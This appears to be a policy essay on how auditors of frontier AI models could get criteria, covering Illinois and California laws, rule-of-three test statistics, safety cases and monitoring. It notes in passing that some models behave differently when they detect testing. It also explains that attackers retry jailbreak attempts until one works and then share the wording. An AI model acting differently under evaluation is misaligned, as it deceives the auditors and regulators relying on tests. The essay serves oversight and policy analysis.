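Access gives an auditor evidence, but the auditor also needs criteria for judging it. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to have "adequate safeguards" in place before releasing any model that could give "meaningful help" to someone planning a biological attack. An auditor who had seen every log and test result would still have to decide how much help is meaningful and which safeguards are adequate. American legislators have mostly left such decisions to the auditor by using phrases whose meaning is less settled than it seems.

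### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the act's definitions don't explain the phrase. To American accountants, "generally accepted auditing standards" means their profession's rules for auditing company accounts, which cover matters such as independence, planning and evidence but don't cover how to test an AI model.

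An auditor in Illinois would therefore have to choose among several sets of rules. Accountants have "attestation" standards for subjects other than accounts, similar to the international standard ISAE 3000. ISO publishes guidance on auditing management systems, and specialists such as METR have developed their own methods.

The choice of auditor could change the result. Accountants need clear criteria, so an accountant might decline to judge a promise of "adequate safeguards", or ask the developer to agree to a more exact version, such as blocking 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. A specialist from another field might use professional judgement instead. Both could claim to have followed the act, but readers couldn't easily compare their reports.

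The voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026 between the White House and leading AI companies has the same gap. It calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether a developer's safeguards work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the agreement doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The criticism is sound, though Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it.

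### "Acceptable levels" of risk

Under the FRONTIER Act's test of "acceptable levels", a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The same test appears in the June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). An assessor applying it would have to make several choices that the definition leaves open.

One missing criterion is the baseline for measuring a model's risks and benefits. If a rival's model already gives the same help with weapons, releasing another may add little risk. It may also add little benefit, since customers could use the rival's model instead. An assessor who considered rivals when estimating the risk but ignored them when estimating the benefits could approve almost any release.

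Another is how to compare lives with money. US agencies often value preventing one death at about $13 million when weighing a regulation's costs and benefits. At that value, a model with $50 billion in benefits would pass even if the assessor expected it to kill 3,800 people. No sensible assessor would approve such a model, so each would have to add a limit that isn't in the text, and they would probably choose different ones.

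### The standards that SB 813 lost

California came close to having official criteria before SB 813 became a different kind of bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a state-designated private body had certified.

By the summer of 2026, the bill no longer included the immunity. It would instead have created a state commission to write two tiers of standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The minimum compliance standard would have set out what an AI system needed to satisfy California law. The advanced safety standard would have been for systems that went well beyond the minimum and achieved demonstrable results. It would have required a system's risk to be "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable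 misuse, and the severity and likelihood of harm. The commission would still have had to turn "appropriate" into criteria an auditor could check, but the bill would at least have given that job to a public body.

Legislators removed the commission and both standards on 24 August, and the Senate gave the bill final approval six days later. The amendment date comes from a letter by the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. California's Government Operations Agency must now consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an independent verification organisation (IVO). It doesn't have to write any standards for AI systems, and applicants propose their own methods.

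The trade group welcomed the removal. In the same letter, it complained that the bill had no meaningful criteria for deciding whether an applicant's methods were technically sound. The deleted standards might have helped supply those criteria. The group wants international bodies such as ISO to write the standards, so that companies don't face different rules in each state. That would improve consistency, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide how much risk to accept.

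### What an audit is worth in court

Under SB 813, an audit under an "identified" standard is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit, so a jury may consider a favourable audit and still find the developer careless.

American courts already treat industry custom in much the same way. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. Following common practice was no defence when the practice was inadequate. SB 813's rule likewise lets a court hold a developer responsible even if it passed an undemanding audit. The immunity in the 2025 version could have prevented a court from doing so.

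Removing the standards also made the rule harder to apply. In July the rule covered standards "published" under the act, which the commission would have issued. The enacted text on GovBuddy refers to "identified" standards, and the Business Software Alliance rightly objects that nobody knows who identifies them or how. The agency must "identify and consider" existing standards while writing its criteria for IVOs, so a court may have to decide whether every standard it identifies this way counts. A developer could argue that they all do, while the injured person could reply that legislators can't have meant every document the agency looked at.

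The trade group also fears that companies will feel obliged to buy voluntary audits to protect themselves in court. It asked for a clause barring anyone from using the lack of an audit to establish negligence. The enacted law says only that it doesn't create liability "solely" for failing to follow a standard, so a lawyer could still cite the missing audit alongside other evidence.

### No agreed method among researchers

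Academic research had no settled method for legislators to copy. Most of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed were proposals, and these took more than 28 forms. Together, the documents assessed 33 different qualities. Fewer than 5% (at most two) referred to an established standard or certification.

The documents covered an average of seven qualities each, and one listed 18. Technical performance was the most common, appearing in 69% of them. Only 10% included compatibility, meaning whether the connections between components work properly, even though the review was specifically about audits of connected systems. Some terms were very broad, such as "trust", which one audit catalogue used to cover fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security.

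Researchers have a reason to propose new methods rather than reuse old ones, so the review may make auditing look more divided than it is in practice. It also left out documents published by ISO and the engineering body IEEE, although it counted how many of the 58 referred to such standards. Still, an Illinois auditor who looks to this literature for "best practices" will find many proposals and little evidence about which ones work.

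### What 30,000 clean tests can show

Suppose the developer makes a more exact promise, that its model will give dangerous biological advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 relevant conversations. An auditor can check this, but only with many tests.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

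| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The auditor would therefore need about 30,000 clean tests to support the promise, or about 47,000 tests if one of them failed. An expert who spent five minutes reading each answer would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000 of them, which is more than a year's work. An AI grader would be faster, but if it missed a fifth of the dangerous answers, the auditor would need 37,500 tests to reach the same conclusion.

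These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 30,000 tests are 300 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the rewording makes no difference, the auditor has only 300 independent tests and can rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 100. The auditor cannot detect this problem from results with no failures, because it would show up only as failures clustering around certain questions.

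Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem because attackers, unlike ordinary users, keep trying until something works. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who automated 50,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could then reuse the successful wording and post it online, and the model might fail almost every time someone copied it. The original test result would still be correct for ordinary users, but it would be a poor measure of how safe the model was.

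Conditions also change after the test. Suppose the developer launches its chatbot in a new country, and 1% of relevant conversations are now in a language that the auditor never tested. If the model fails in 5% of those conversations, these failures alone raise the overall failure rate to 5 in 10,000, five times the promised limit.

Repeated testing can't establish the chance of the disaster itself, because each model is released only once. If a model's benefits were worth $50 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the model would pass the federal test only if the chance of disaster were below 0.5%. To establish this with the rule of three, an auditor would need to watch about 600 independent releases end without a disaster. An assessor would instead have to estimate the chance from indirect evidence and explain the reasoning.

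### Whether the test measures the danger

A large test can still measure the wrong thing. A developer might use 1,000 multiple-choice questions about viruses to decide whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A high score shows that the model knows the facts, but not that it could help a beginner work out why an experiment failed, which may be where most beginners get stuck. A model with a lower score might be better at helping with failed experiments.

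A more realistic test would give beginners a harmless laboratory task and compare those who used the model with those who didn't. Such a trial takes much longer, and its result depends on who takes part, since students who gave up after an afternoon would reveal little about what a determined group could do in a year. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

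The research literature contains the same kind of mismatch. Davis and colleagues describe a study that was presented as an audit of AI systems for detecting skin cancer but measured only the systems' performance, such as the share of cancers they detected. A hospital would also need to know whether doctors saw the systems' warnings and acted on them.

### How long a conclusion lasts

People read a finding that safeguards are adequate as a forecast, and it can quickly become wrong. An audit of last year's accounts doesn't go out of date this way, because it covers a period that has ended. Neither does a compliance audit, because if a developer kept its promises in 2028, that will still be true in 2030.

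For example, an auditor might find in March that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. In May the developer lets the model run programs and work unattended overnight. Even if the model's weights haven't changed, nobody should rely on the March conclusion any more.

The law gives little guidance on when a change to a model is big enough to require a new review. Illinois requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies. The June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives gave useful examples of changes, such as releasing a model's weights or adding a feature, but counted them only if they were significant and "necessitated" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This test is circular because a developer may not know whether a change is dangerous until after assessing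 it.

An auditor could deal with this by making the conclusion conditional. The report would name the model version, the tools it could use and the safeguards in place, and list the changes that would invalidate the finding. A simpler option is to give the conclusion an expiry date. Desai describes a new service that combines accountants' reports on security controls with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that involves retesting every quarter. Quarterly retesting is much better than annual retesting, though three months is still a long time for a product that changes weekly.

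### Which deviations to report

An Illinois auditor must describe "material deviations" from the act's requirements, but the act doesn't define that term either. In accounting, an error is material if it could reasonably influence someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors often start with a threshold, such as 5% of profit before tax, and then consider whether a smaller error matters for some other reason.

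The percentage of commitments a developer has met is a poor measure of safety. A developer that ran 38 of 40 promised tests would score 95%, but the two missing tests might be the only ones on biological weapons. Publishing a report one day late probably wouldn't matter, although a dozen late approvals in a year could mean that staff treat approval as a formality.

The auditor could better judge materiality by asking whether the deviation could have changed a decision to release or restrict a model. By this criterion, the missing biological tests would be material and the late report immaterial in most cases. The auditor would still have to guess what managers would have done with results they never had. To let readers check that judgement, the auditor could list the deviations it considered too minor to report in full.

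### Possible ways to supply the criteria

Legislators could set fixed thresholds, as China does for chatbots. A rule that a model must refuse 99% of a standard set of dangerous requests would be easy to check and would treat every developer alike. But developers could train their models on the test, and a single successful attack could make the figure meaningless. Thresholds also become outdated quickly. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

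Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, prefers a single public goal, with competing verifiers who choose their own methods and are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve methods for common harms, where mistakes soon become visible, but it would help much less with rare catastrophes.

A safety case is more flexible than a threshold. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades. A developer might claim that releasing its model would not materially increase the risk of a biological attack, and support this with three further claims:

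- A filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests.
- The model refuses 99% of those that get past the filter.
- Staff detect and ban 99% of the users who get past both, before they learn enough to be dangerous.

If the three safeguards fail independently, a dangerous request succeeds one time in a million. The auditor can test each claim and look for a weakness that the safeguards share. If wording that gets past the filter always gets past the model too, a dangerous request succeeds one time in 10,000. Testing the filter alone against a fixed threshold would not reveal this shared weakness.

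The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want a favourable conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and had missed the serious dangers. The review also criticised the independent adviser for failing to do its job properly. An AI auditor would need the time and authority to look for reasons the argument might be wrong. Someone would still have to decide whether one in 10,000 is safe enough.

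Continuous monitoring handles change best because it examines the system as people use it. But dangerous use is rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 10 million daily conversations are truly dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would find nine of the ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Staff couldn't read all of these carefully, so they would have to set a threshold for alarms, which again requires deciding how much risk to accept. Monitoring also finds some failures only after they have happened, which is too late if the failure is catastrophic.

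The last approach is to develop criteria gradually from early audits, much as courts develop law by deciding cases. Several laws and proposals allow for this. In Illinois, the state emergency agency must report every year from 2029 and recommend any changes to the act. California's IVOs must send the state yearly summaries of their standards and methods. A bill in the New York State Senate would require officials to update the rules for outside verifiers when gaps emerge in practice. The June federal draft would have had a government centre analyse audit reports and use them to develop guidelines.

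Officials can learn from early audits only what the reports contain, and developers may redact much of the evidence. With so few companies to audit, the first two or three auditors could also adopt lenient habits that later auditors treat as normal. A public body should therefore review the early audits and decide which methods to keep, instead of letting the most common ones become the standard by default.

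These approaches work better together than alone. A safety case could set out the argument, use tests and monitoring as evidence, and include fixed limits for the few dangers that experts know how to measure. Early audits would show which parts of such arguments tend to fail.

### Whether to require audits before criteria exist

The Business Software Alliance argues that legislators should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should evaluate. It warns that a state scheme could favour particular methods before anyone knows whether they are the right ones. Customers could also trust a favourable report too much.

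In the meantime, the trade group recommends risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies usually carry out themselves. These are useful, but a company assessing its own product still needs to know how much risk is too much, and without an auditor nobody outside the company can see how it decided.

Anthropic has changed its position on testing. In 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wrote that it wasn't obvious which standards would work, and that the way to find out was to build a trial testing system. By June 2026, its chief executive was calling for compulsory tests, with the power to block a release if a model fell short of "high standards of safety", although those standards are still mostly unwritten.

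The committee's analysis also describes an audit done before there was an official standard to apply. In the 1980s, an audit of American Airlines' flight-booking software, which other airlines also used, found that it listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president told Congress that the system had been created to gain this advantage. The audit's findings gave regulators the facts they needed to write a standard.

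That case supports requiring audits now, provided that auditors mainly report facts. An auditor doesn't need an agreed definition of "adequate" to establish that a developer skipped a test it had promised, or that a filter let through 40 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The Illinois audit mostly covers facts like these. Assessors can also give a reasoned opinion on the safeguards without a pass mark. For instance, a proposal that Anthropic published in June would have an outside evaluator review a developer's risk report and state whether the evaluator disagreed with any of the main claims.

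If the law let one assessor block a model's release by applying a test as vague as "acceptable levels", the developer could lose billions of dollars because of one person's guess about a very unlikely event. Another assessor could let a dangerous model through on an equally uncertain guess. Before giving assessors this power, legislators should decide how much risk they will accept and how sure an assessor must be to approve a model for sale.
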